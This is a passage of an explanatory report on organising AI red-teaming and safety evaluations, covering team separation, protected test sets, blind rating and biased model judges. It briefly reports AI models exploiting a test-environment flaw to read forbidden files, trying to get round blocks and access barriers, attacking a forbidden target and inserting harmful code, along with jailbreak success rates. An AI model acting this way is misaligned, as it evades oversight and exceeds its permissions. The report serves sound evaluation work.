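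How strictly a team applies the table should depend on what the score will be used for, much as the standards for airborne software require more independence where a failure could kill people. If the team will use the score only to choose what to fix next, one team can do everything. If the score will support an ordinary release or a published safety figure, the table applies as written. If a single failure could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should treat every "control" entry that involves rating or the golden set as "apart", and pay outsiders to run some of the tests.

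### A team of twelve

A hypothetical team of twelve works 480 hours a week in total. It has a leader, two engineers who train the model, two biologists and seven general red teamers. The leader chooses the threats and writes the rating rules. She also recommends whether to release the model, and her manager always agrees. The biologists and general red teamers invent attacks, rate their own attacks, write golden items and produce training examples.

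The worst problem by the table's standards is that the same nine people write both the golden set and the training data. They also rate their own attacks without any control, and nothing stops the leader from softening a rule when a release is late.

One option is to keep a single team but have members rate each other's attacks with the names hidden. One biologist and one general red teamer take over the golden set and stop inventing attacks or producing training data. The leader sets the rules before each test, and her manager decides on release using a threshold written down in advance.

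Rating takes longer when attackers don't rate answers to their own prompts. An attacker needs about four minutes to rate such an answer, so the team used to rate 1,200 answers in 80 hours. Someone else has to work out what the prompt was trying to do and needs six minutes, which raises the total to 120 hours. That leaves 40 fewer hours for inventing attacks. Only one of the team's two biologists now writes attacks, so the other will always know who wrote the biology prompts. The other biologist also produces training data, so a biologist from outside the team has to check the biology labels in the golden set.

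The other option is to divide the team. The leader, the engineers, one biologist and four general red teamers become the builders, who find and repair weaknesses. The other biologist and three general red teamers become the judges. They choose their own threats, write their own golden set and report to a manager who isn't responsible for the builders. They can read the builders' attacks but give the builders only general findings.

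| Hours a week | One team | Swapped rating | Builders and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats and writing rules | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Inventing attacks that feed repairs | 160 | 115 | 80 |
| Inventing attacks only for judging | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Rating | 80 | 120 | 75 |
| Writing the golden set | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Producing training data | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Training | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Coordination, records and release | 20 | 25 | 30 |

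Dividing the team halves the hours spent on attacks that are used to guide repairs. It also leaves the judges 45 hours a week for rating, enough for 450 answers. At a failure rate of about 3%, the margin of error on a week's ratings grows from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. The judges' biologist has no expert colleague to rate her attacks, so the company needs an outside biologist for about eight hours a week.

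In the earlier example, where the true failure rate is 10.8%, swapping the rating raises the reported figure only from 2.5% to 3.1%, because the golden set still comes from people who learned the same attacks as their colleagues. If the judges manage to write a fifth of their items in styles that the builders don't know, and the chatbot fails on 24% of those items, the reported figure is 6.4%, which is much closer to the true rate but still too low.

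The true rate may also rise after the division, because the builders have less time to look for weaknesses. All four judges were producing training data the month before, so they can't reuse their old ideas in their first golden set and treat it as a new test.

For a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries, swapped rating is probably enough, especially if the team buys some golden items from outside. If the model has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous, separating the duties is worth the lost hours. Even then, four judges trained in the same office as the builders can't replace an outside test.

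### A team of three

Mara now works with two colleagues, Tom and Iris, and they have 120 hours a week between them. They can't form two groups, but they can separate the duties for each attack. If Mara invents an attack, she can also write the training example that repairs the weakness, because she understands it best. Tom rates the answer, and Iris rates a random tenth of Tom's cases without seeing his marks. At six minutes per rating, 300 attacks a week take 33 hours to rate, including Iris's checks. Tom's ratings won't be fully blind, since he has probably read enough of Mara's prompts to recognise them.

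Rotation works for rating attacks but not for keeping the golden set. If Tom rates Mara's attacks this month and Iris rates them next month, Iris may notice that Tom was too generous. But if Tom keeps the golden set this month and produces training data next month, he will still remember the test, and after three months of rotation everyone will have seen the set.

The golden set should therefore come from someone else. Twenty hours of a freelance red teamer's time costs $1,540 at the middle of Mercor's pay range. In that time the freelancer might write 60 prompts, run them, rate the answers and report a score with a general description of the failures. If the prompts resemble real attacks and none of them causes a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 5%. That may be enough for a parcel chatbot. A team of three that needs to rule out a failure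 rate of one in a thousand has to pay for a much larger outside test or leave the dangerous feature out.

Someone who does not attack, grade or train the model should decide whether to release it. In a small company that person is often the founder, who also wants to sell the product. A written threshold helps because the founder would have to overrule it openly to release a model that misses it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders.

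### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do

Google's guidance for developers gives a good example of separating the work of improving a model from the work of judging it. Development evaluations compare the model with its launch criteria throughout training. Assurance evaluations are run by a group outside the model team, usually at the end of an important stage. That group keeps strict control of the datasets, and only high-level insights go back into training. Google also warns against using test data to train the model or its classifiers.

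Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for red teaming. Specialists outside the model development team attack the model by hand, and that team receives high-level findings. Expert teams also set the child safety thresholds that the model had to meet before launch. Google DeepMind does not say who rates the attacks, so the specialists may be rating their own attacks.

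Google DeepMind's published safety scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from automated tests that it used to improve the model during development. The human red teamers were better placed to judge the model, but the company reports only that their testing showed safety similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and that they found "no egregious concerns".

Google doesn't keep all attackers away from training, since its automated attacker supplied training data for Gemini 2.5. This fits the distinction as long as the repair is judged using someone else's attacks. Google has released several models since November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists an update for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, so the details of the arrangement may have changed.

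Anthropic relies more on its own staff, and ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the models. Outside evaluators also tested different versions of the model, and their findings contributed to the launch decision. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

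Anthropic also engages crowd workers through data companies for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing the better of two answers, and these choices can serve as training data. The same workforce therefore supplies training data, ratings and attacks, although individual workers may do only one of these jobs. Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the new card's opening section, which is where the earlier card covers crowd workers and outside testing.

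Much of the separation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is between the models that attack during training and those that attack during testing. Half of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also kept the attackers for a harder test out of training. In that test, the attackers adapt over several messages and the model must withstand every attempt. OpenAI regards GPT-6 Astra's better results on this test as promising evidence that its training carries over to other attackers.

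OpenAI still used GPT-Red both to train GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection and to test it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests count success differently, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much a model benefits from being tested by an attacker it trained against. But Gray Swan's result is the better guide to attacks that GPT-Red would not have written.

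OpenAI also kept two of its alignment tests separate from training by building them after GPT-6 Astra's training had ended. In one, an automatic reviewer blocks the model's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the other, the model runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A team of three could use this method because it needs no extra staff. However, it doesn't add new ideas, and each test is new to only one generation of models.

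New test ideas from outsiders can reveal behavior that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult hacking tasks of its own design, in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

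The institute's scenario differed from OpenAI's, and GPT-6 Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, which may have made it more likely to attack. OpenAI had warned that its result of zero was limited evidence, because the exercise tested only two planted targets.

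## Writing and protecting the golden set

Barring trainers from the golden set determines who may write it, but the writers still have to decide what it should contain. Suppose the four judges from the divided team of twelve want 1,000 items to test a general chatbot.

The people who write the golden set begin by listing the harms, attackers and kinds of conversation it should represent, so that readers know what the failure rate covers. For phishing, they might include people who ask outright, people who copy a trick from the internet and people who spread the request over several messages. If users later report phishing emails that the chatbot wrote in response to a kind of request not on the list, the list was too narrow.

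They then recruit authors who haven't supplied attacks for training. The judges should ask where each author's ideas come from, since the trainers may have used the same AI model or public dataset. The person who keeps the golden set should also search the training data for close matches, which doesn't require showing the golden set to the trainers. If the chatbot handles one author's attacks much better than other people's attacks in the same style, that author's work may have reached the trainers by another route.

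Quotas stop a few people or a few tricks from dominating the golden set. With a limit of 50 items per author, the judges need at least 20 authors.

Quotas for attack styles take more thought, because a rare style can end up with too few items. Suppose attacks spread over several messages make up 10% of real attacks, and the judges write 100 of them for a set of 1,000 items. If the chatbot fails on 24% of those 100, the margin of error for that rate is about 8 points. With 300 such items, it is just under 5, but the judges must then weight the results to match the real mix of attacks. If the chatbot fails on 2% of the other 700 items, the raw failure rate is 8.6%, while the weighted rate is 4.2%.

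Style quotas also can't cover a style that nobody has listed, so the judges should ask authors who have never seen the list to write some of the items. If nearly all of these items fit a listed style, either the list is unusually complete or the new authors learned from the same sources as the judges.

### Disputed labels and the raters who disagree

Two people with different backgrounds should label each item separately before they discuss it. If they still disagree after rereading the criteria, the judges should mark the item as disputed and keep it. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, argues that ambiguous prompts often test the most important boundaries, and that most benchmarks either give them unreliable scores or quietly drop them. If 40 of the 1,000 items are disputed and the chatbot fails on 29 of the others, the judges can report a failure rate of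 2.9% to 6.9%, depending on how many disputed items count as failures. If a golden set has almost no disputes, the second person may have seen the first person's labels.

Disputed labels do more damage in the gold items that check raters. In an invented example, Mara writes 20 gold items, 14 of which are clear. The other six are phishing emails from novels, so clumsy that nobody would click, and she labels them unsafe. All 20 raters get the clear items right. Ten agree with Mara about the emails and score 100%. The other ten think the emails are harmless and score 70%. The pass mark is 80%, so the team removes the ten raters who disagreed with Mara.

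The ordinary queue contains 1,000 answers, of which 30 are clearly unsafe and 100 are doubtful in the same way as the clumsy emails. Each answer goes to one rater. Before the removals, the raters would have marked about 80 as unsafe, an attack success rate of 8%. Afterwards, the remaining raters mark 130, or 13%. If Tom had written the gold items and labelled the clumsy emails safe, the team would have removed the other ten raters and reported 3%.

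Two raters picked at random used to agree on a doubtful answer 47% of the time, and now they always agree. This proves very little, because the team chose them for agreeing with Mara. Real raters also make careless mistakes, so the split would be less clean, but the bias would be in the same direction.

A better method is to have several groups write gold items and label one another's without seeing the original labels. The team then scores raters only on items that every group labelled the same way. In the example, all 20 raters would keep their jobs, but someone who got only nine of the 14 clear items right would not. The six clumsy emails can stay in the queue to show how much raters disagree. The method won't help if all the groups share the same mistaken view, and it doesn't show which raters are good at hard cases.

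A team that has already removed raters can check which items those raters got wrong. A careless rater's errors will be scattered, but if ten people failed the same six items, the team should recheck the labels. The team should also keep every vote, because a majority label doesn't show whether all three raters agreed or one was outvoted.

### Splitting the set and limiting feedback

Once the labels are settled, the judges divide the items into a development set, which the builders may study, and a held-out set. Keeping all the variants of a prompt together is safer than dividing at random, which could put Mara's novelist in one set and her screenwriter in the other. Dividing by author is safer still, since a model can learn a writer's habits from the development set. If a search finds the same template in both sets, the judges need to divide the items again.

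Someone has to log who opens the held-out items and when, including automated jobs and model judges. The log should also record every outside company whose servers received an item. A single entry for someone who trains the model shows that the separation has failed. A log without such entries is weaker evidence that it held, because people can copy files or describe an item in conversation.

The judges should give the builders only a score and general findings, and should also limit how often they can run the test. Suppose the builders submit 20 versions of the chatbot, all of which truly fail on 5% of attacks. If their results on the 1,000 items vary independently, the best version will appear to fail on only about 3.7%, by luck alone. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama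 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the strongest. The builders are getting too much feedback if the held-out score keeps improving while user complaints and outside test results stay the same.

Hiding how much each part of the test counts can also help. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which an employer announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. Workers who dislike risk then spread their effort over every task, because they can't tell which tasks will count more. The judges could similarly publish the attack styles they test but keep the weights secret.

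An item should leave the held-out set if the builders have seen it or if it has gone to a company that may keep it. It can move to the development set, where it will still show whether an old repair has held. To find exposed items that nobody reported, the judges can compare a system's results on old items with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. GPT-4, for example, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones.

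### A stable core with rotating items

Replacing items keeps the test up to date, but it makes scores hard to compare. If the failure rate rises from 6% to 8%, the chatbot may have become less safe or the new attacks may be harder. A fixed set avoids this problem, but it becomes less relevant as attackers change their methods, and more people see it every year.

The judges can do both by keeping 200 items as a stable core and replacing some of the other 800 every few months. Suppose the January model fails on 6% of each part. By July, the judges have replaced all 800 rotating items, and the July model fails on 3% of the core and 9% of the rotating items, so the combined failure rate has risen from 6% to 7.8%. The result on the core suggests that the model has improved, but a drop from twelve failures to six could be chance. The judges therefore run the January model on the new rotating items.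 It fails on 15% of them, so the new attacks are harder and the July model does better on them.

If the developer still has the old model, rerunning it on the fresh items is the better comparison, because nobody could have trained either model on items written after both were finished. The core is for comparisons over several years. The judges should protect it by using it only for major releases, and should report scores on the core and the fresh items separately. If scores on the core keep rising while each new model does no better than the last on fresh items, people have probably been training on something close to the core.

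The rule for retiring items can also affect the failure rate. MLCommons plans to rotate prompts when measurements show, for instance, that they no longer distinguish between models. That is sensible for ranking models, but if the judges drop every item that all models pass, the remaining items will be harder and the failure rate will rise even though no model has changed.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

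MLCommons's safety benchmark, AILuminate, applies several of these steps on a large scale. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Developers can obtain half of the prompts for practice, and the other half form a hidden official test. MLCommons keeps more prompts in reserve to replace hidden ones and check for overfitting.

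MLCommons invited six of more than 25 candidate organisations to submit full proposals for writing the prompts, then chose three main suppliers. Each wrote roughly a third of the prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and over two kinds of user. One kind asks for harmful material directly, while the other knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Suppliers had to record whether an AI model had written or translated any part of a prompt, and their contracts forbade them to sell the same prompts to anyone else.

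The practice and hidden prompts come from a random division of one pool, so they have the same authors and attack styles. Practice results therefore predict official ones well, but a chatbot that has adapted to the three suppliers' habits will have the same advantage on both tests. Ghosh and colleagues report that a licence forbids training on the sample prompts. Even so, MLCommons' *Technical Users* says that developers can use a practice test during alignment, the stage when they train a model to behave well, so the results can guide their choices. MLCommons could measure the advantage by leaving one supplier out of the practice set and checking whether models do worse on that supplier's hidden prompts, though the practice test would then predict official results less well.

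MLCommons says that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, or how well a benchmark stays useful over time, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. The scores come from *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, in which McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people and 196 ways to reduce the risk. They based the numbers on expert judgement, estimating, for example, that refusing to run a test on demand makes it 70% less likely that developers will wear the test out through unlimited runs. MLCommons calls this framework independent, but six of its eleven authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. AILuminate's safeguards are real, but its score is partly a self-assessment.

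Hiding the prompts also doesn't make them less familiar. The original test uses only single messages and no expert attackers, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would succeed much more often. In a preliminary study they report, the company PRISM Eval used software to revise attacks in response to a model's answers, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A chatbot could therefore do well on 12,000 prompts that its developer has never seen and still fail against an attacker who persists for a few minutes.

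MLCommons now also offers a jailbreak benchmark and plans to recruit a wider range of prompt authors, including members of the public, hired specialists and volunteers from its member organisations. More variety should help, but the group that developed AILuminate included employees of Google and Meta, whose models AILuminate grades, so some volunteers may also work for companies that the benchmark tests. MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why, which would let an auditor check for such conflicts.

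### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Most arrangements for hidden tests have a gap. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the prompts there. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check. The developer could instead hand over the model itself, but developers rarely do this because the model is so valuable.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way round this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a test run inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the running software. The developer and the evaluator both check this fingerprint, then the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted prompts. The test runs only after both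 have approved the code, and the results go to whichever side they agreed on.

The developer's own code could still leak the prompts. The full design therefore lets each side inspect the other's code. Either side can hide trade secrets in its code, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit institute that audits AI companies, decrypted and rated the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class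 AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

Trask and colleagues published no safety score, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini. They found that the method could run a company's private model against someone else's private test. The main difficulty was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The report puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's tests of its own chips. An earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old public model, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the trial's test had five questions.

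The pilot fell short of the full design in ways that matter for independence. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in an inspectable form, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without seeing all of it. Secure enclaves protect users from a cloud provider they don't trust, as long as the provider doesn't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its own services signed and verified the fingerprint. The arrangement should prevent accidental leaks, such as an engineer adding old test logs to a training set. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would want another company to run the machine and verify the software.

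Google's feedback was also limited. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with a general account of the results and a few numbers. Google could learn where its model was weak without receiving the prompts. But AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, and running them in an enclave couldn't add attack styles that their writers didn't know. The Singapore institute's prompts probably added more variety, because people who know the country can think of harms that a general American test would miss.

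### Suppliers that sell both training data and tests

Some companies sell training data to developers and also rank the resulting models with private tests. The best known is Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards. Its 2023 *Test and Evaluation Vision* lists data, fine-tuning, red teaming and evaluation among the company's services. According to the document, when red teamers find a failure, they can add it to a test set for future tracking, and the model can be trained further to fix it. A test set built this way can show whether known failures have been fixed, but not whether the model resists new attacks.

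ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* criticises this combination for two reasons. A supplier has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers. Even if the supplier is scrupulous, the same annotators may write training examples and later judge the models, so they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

In the essay's test of the second problem, two AI models stood in for two suppliers' annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 50.7% of the comparisons, while Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained model in only 39.1%.

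This is a smaller version of the favouritism that Li and colleagues measured, with the same limits for safety work. The essay's bias figures, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, come from the same gap of 93 votes divided by different totals, so they don't support its suggestion that the two may judge differently. With only two judges, the experiment can't show whether one or both were biased.

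Scale AI's published safeguards answer part of the criticism. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI keeps the SEAL prompts private, excludes models that may already have seen them, has subject experts review each test, explains its methods and plans outside reviews. These measures make it harder to train on the test, but they don't show whether the people who write or judge it also produce training data for the models it ranks. Truong and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, but they cite the same essay and add no new evidence.

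The essay suggests that evaluators publish their financial ties to developers and separate the two sides of their business, as banks must with some divisions. Truong and colleagues would keep test questions secret but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it works, as the makers of the American SAT exam do. A developer buying a private test could also ask the supplier to use writers and raters who have never worked on its training data, and to provide records an auditor can check.

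Toloka, a data company that says it prepared 12,000 of the English and French prompts in MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, also advertises its own ranking of models. MLCommons can forbid suppliers to resell the prompts, but the people who wrote them may reuse the same tricks when another customer pays them for training data.

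## Grading the attacks, by people and by models

Keeping a golden set secret does not ensure that anyone grades the answers fairly. In one of the largest early red-teaming studies, the attackers graded their own attacks.

### Attackers who rated their own success

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's chatbots from 324 American crowdworkers. The workers tried to get a chatbot to say something harmful, usually in one to four exchanges, and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. They didn't know which of several models they were attacking. They reported success in about 35% of attacks.

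Three other people then rated each of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For attackers and reviewers together, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and the rest as failures, and to 0.55 when they then included only the reviewers.

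The attackers therefore disagreed with the reviewers slightly more than the reviewers disagreed with each other. Self-interest might explain this, but the reviewers could also discuss examples in a shared chat channel, which may have brought their standards closer together. Kappa measures only how often raters agree, so it can't show whether the attackers overrated or underrated their attacks. The clearer finding is that people with no stake in an attack often disagree about whether it worked. The researchers had left "harmful" undefined, and they weren't sure the workers had the expertise to judge an answer about making methamphetamine.

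The attackers also supplied training data. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores harmlessness, then trained some of its chatbots to earn high scores from that model. These chatbots became harder to attack as they got larger according to the harmlessness score, but size made no clear difference to the attackers' own ratings. Ganguli and colleagues expected these chatbots to score well, because the training aimed directly at the score. The attackers' ratings are better evidence here because they played no part in training, even though the attackers had also supplied the training data and were rating themselves.

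### Eight graders, one set of answers

Outside graders can disagree just as much if they apply different rules. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the decision to the grading model.

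To see how much this matters, the researchers ran eight automatic graders from these papers on the same answers. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, adding computer-generated text designed to get past refusals. One of the researchers read all 1,040 answers and counted 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3 as successful. The automatic graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

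The eight graders agreed about most answers, unanimously rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human reader had counted as successful, so they disagreed about most of the answers that determine the score.

Two automated graders ranked the safety of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise successful attacks, gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews written by Llama 3, while the moderation tool had flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The human reader found little difference between the models.

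A developer that switched from the moderation tool to the classifier between two releases could report a 75% fall in successful attacks on Llama 3 without changing the model. The reported rate also depends on the cutoff for success. With one grader that gave scores from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if 3 or more counted as a success but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

Graders agreed more on which attack worked better when the difference was large. Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, which disables a model's tendency to refuse. Every grader rated it far more successful than the other attack, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the grader.

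The human labels depend on one person's rules as well. For weapons and hacking, the reader counted any answer that supplied the requested steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer had to be plausible enough to do harm. Mara's clumsy phishing email falls between the two, and her team has to choose a rule before anyone can grade it.

### How to rate blind

Suppose a team wants a fair grading of 200 transcripts.

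1. **Write the rules before anyone sees the results.** The team tries them on a few old transcripts, rewrites whatever the raters find unclear, and then fixes them, as Wan and colleagues did. The rules should state whether a harmful answer has to be usable, and what to do with a warning followed by help.
2. **Hide the author and the model.** Someone who won't be rating removes names and attackers' notes but leaves the conversation complete. Mixing in answers from an older model makes it harder to guess which result the team is hoping for.
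3. **Give every transcript to two raters.** They work separately, and at least one should know the subject.
4. **Send disputes to a third rater.** This person doesn't see the earlier ratings, and also gets some transcripts on which the first two raters agreed, so that being in the pile doesn't mark a case as doubtful.
5. **Ask the attackers only about facts.** Mara can explain in writing what an encoded message says or which bank an email imitates. She can't say whether the attack worked.
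6. **Reveal the names after the last rating.** The team keeps every original vote, including those that the third rater overruled.

At six minutes per rating, two raters need a total of 40 hours for the 200 transcripts. If they disagree about 40, the third rater needs four hours, plus a little for the extra cases. The work would cost about $3,400 at the middle of Mercor's pay range.

Even a blind rater can be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer rating questions without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That doesn't prove the new verdicts were right, but it means a few inconsistent raters can decide many labels. A team can check for this by having raters regrade 20 transcripts a week later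 and counting how many ratings change. A rater who reverses five of them either needs clearer rules or doesn't know the subject.

### Agreement and leniency

Blind rating costs more than letting the team grade itself, so it is worth checking whether the two give different results. In this invented example, the team that both attacks and trains the chatbot grades the 200 transcripts, and blind outsiders grade them too. "Failure" means the chatbot failed, so the attack worked.

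| | Outsiders: failure | Outsiders: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking team: failure | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Attacking team: pass | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The two sides agree on 160 transcripts, or 80%, but some of that agreement is due to chance. The team calls 35% of the transcripts failures and the outsiders 45%. If each side had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said "failure" 15.75% of the time (0.35 × 0.45) and "pass" 35.75% of the time (0.65 × 0.55), so they would have agreed on 51.5%.

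Cohen's kappa, a version of the statistic for two raters, measures how much of the possible improvement over luck they achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.59

The 40 disagreements are lopsided, although many teams would accept the overall result without looking further. In 30 of them the outsiders saw a failure where the team saw a pass, and in the other 10 the reverse happened. The team reports a failure rate of 35% and the outsiders report 45%.

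McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If neither side were more lenient, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the 40 would split roughly 20 to 20. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 30, in either direction, would happen by chance about 2 times in 1,000. The team is therefore very probably more lenient than the outsiders.

Kappa would not have revealed that the disagreements were lopsided, because it would have been only marginally lower, at 0.58, if they had split 20 to 20. Ganguli and colleagues' agreement figures also don't show whether the disagreements were lopsided for their attackers. Plain agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. In Wan and colleagues' data, a grader that passed every answer would have agreed with the human reader 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

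McNemar's test can easily miss real leniency in a small check. With 40 transcripts in the same proportions, the disagreements would split 2 to 6, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. The test also treats each transcript as separate evidence. If 25 of the 30 transcripts that only the outsiders failed are versions of Mara's novelist prompt, those 25 reflect a single disagreement about fiction, so the team should count related prompts together.

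The test also doesn't show who is right. The outsiders may have misunderstood harmless answers, so a third rater has to review the disputes. If that person confirms 24 of the 30 failures that only the outsiders marked and 4 of the 10 that only the team marked, the final count is 88 failures, or 44%, and the team's figure was nine points too low.

### One model family in every role

Companies increasingly use models as attackers and judges, as OpenAI did. A developer could build the attacker, the chatbot and the judge from the same family of models.

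The attacker writes 1,000 prompts in the styles its training makes likely. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 200 of them. The judge recognises 160 of these answers as harmful. It passes the other 40 because they open with a polite refusal and give the harmful part afterwards, a pattern common in this family of models.

The judge's verdicts then become the training signal. The chatbot learns to avoid the answers that the judge caught, and it gets the same reward for a polite opening followed by harmful help as for a real refusal. The attacker earns nothing for prompts that produce such answers, so it stops looking for them. After several rounds, the results might look like this:

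| Per 1,000 attacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 160 | 10 |
| Harmful answers that the judge misses | 40 | 70 |
| Measured failure rate | 16% | 1% |
| True failure rate | 20% | 8% |

Although the chatbot is safer, the developer has removed only 60% of the failures, not the 94% it believes. A human team that attacks, grades and trains can make the same mistake, but when models do all three jobs, they repeat it thousands of times without anyone reading the answers.

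The numbers are invented, but models do give answers of this kind. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots protect children, found that harmful help after a refusal was the second most common failure in the models it tested.

Any judge with a fixed blind spot can cause this problem, but the blind spot is more likely to match the chatbot's habits when both models come from the same family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a judge and a related model can't count as independent verification.

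A judge's scores can also transmit preferences unrelated to the answers it grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers told a judge model that it loved a particular animal, then had it score lists of invented words or numbers written by another model. The scores had no apparent connection to animals, but training on them could still pass on the preference. In the basic experiment, both models started from the same base model, as they might in a developer's automated training loop. A more harmful trait, such as a judge's tolerance for a certain kind of bad advice, might spread the same way.

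### How much do model judges favour their relatives?

Most recent experiments find that models show some favouritism towards their own answers, though its size depends heavily on the judging task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places.

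Hiding the names barely changed the advantage. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, so a developer can't make a model judge impartial just by hiding the names.

Rankings may exaggerate the problem for safety work, where a judge usually grades one answer at a time. Ansari and colleagues found a mixed pattern when they looked at scores instead. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Some judges are stricter than others. The researchers had not finished comparing the results with doctors' ratings, so it is unclear which judges were most accurate.

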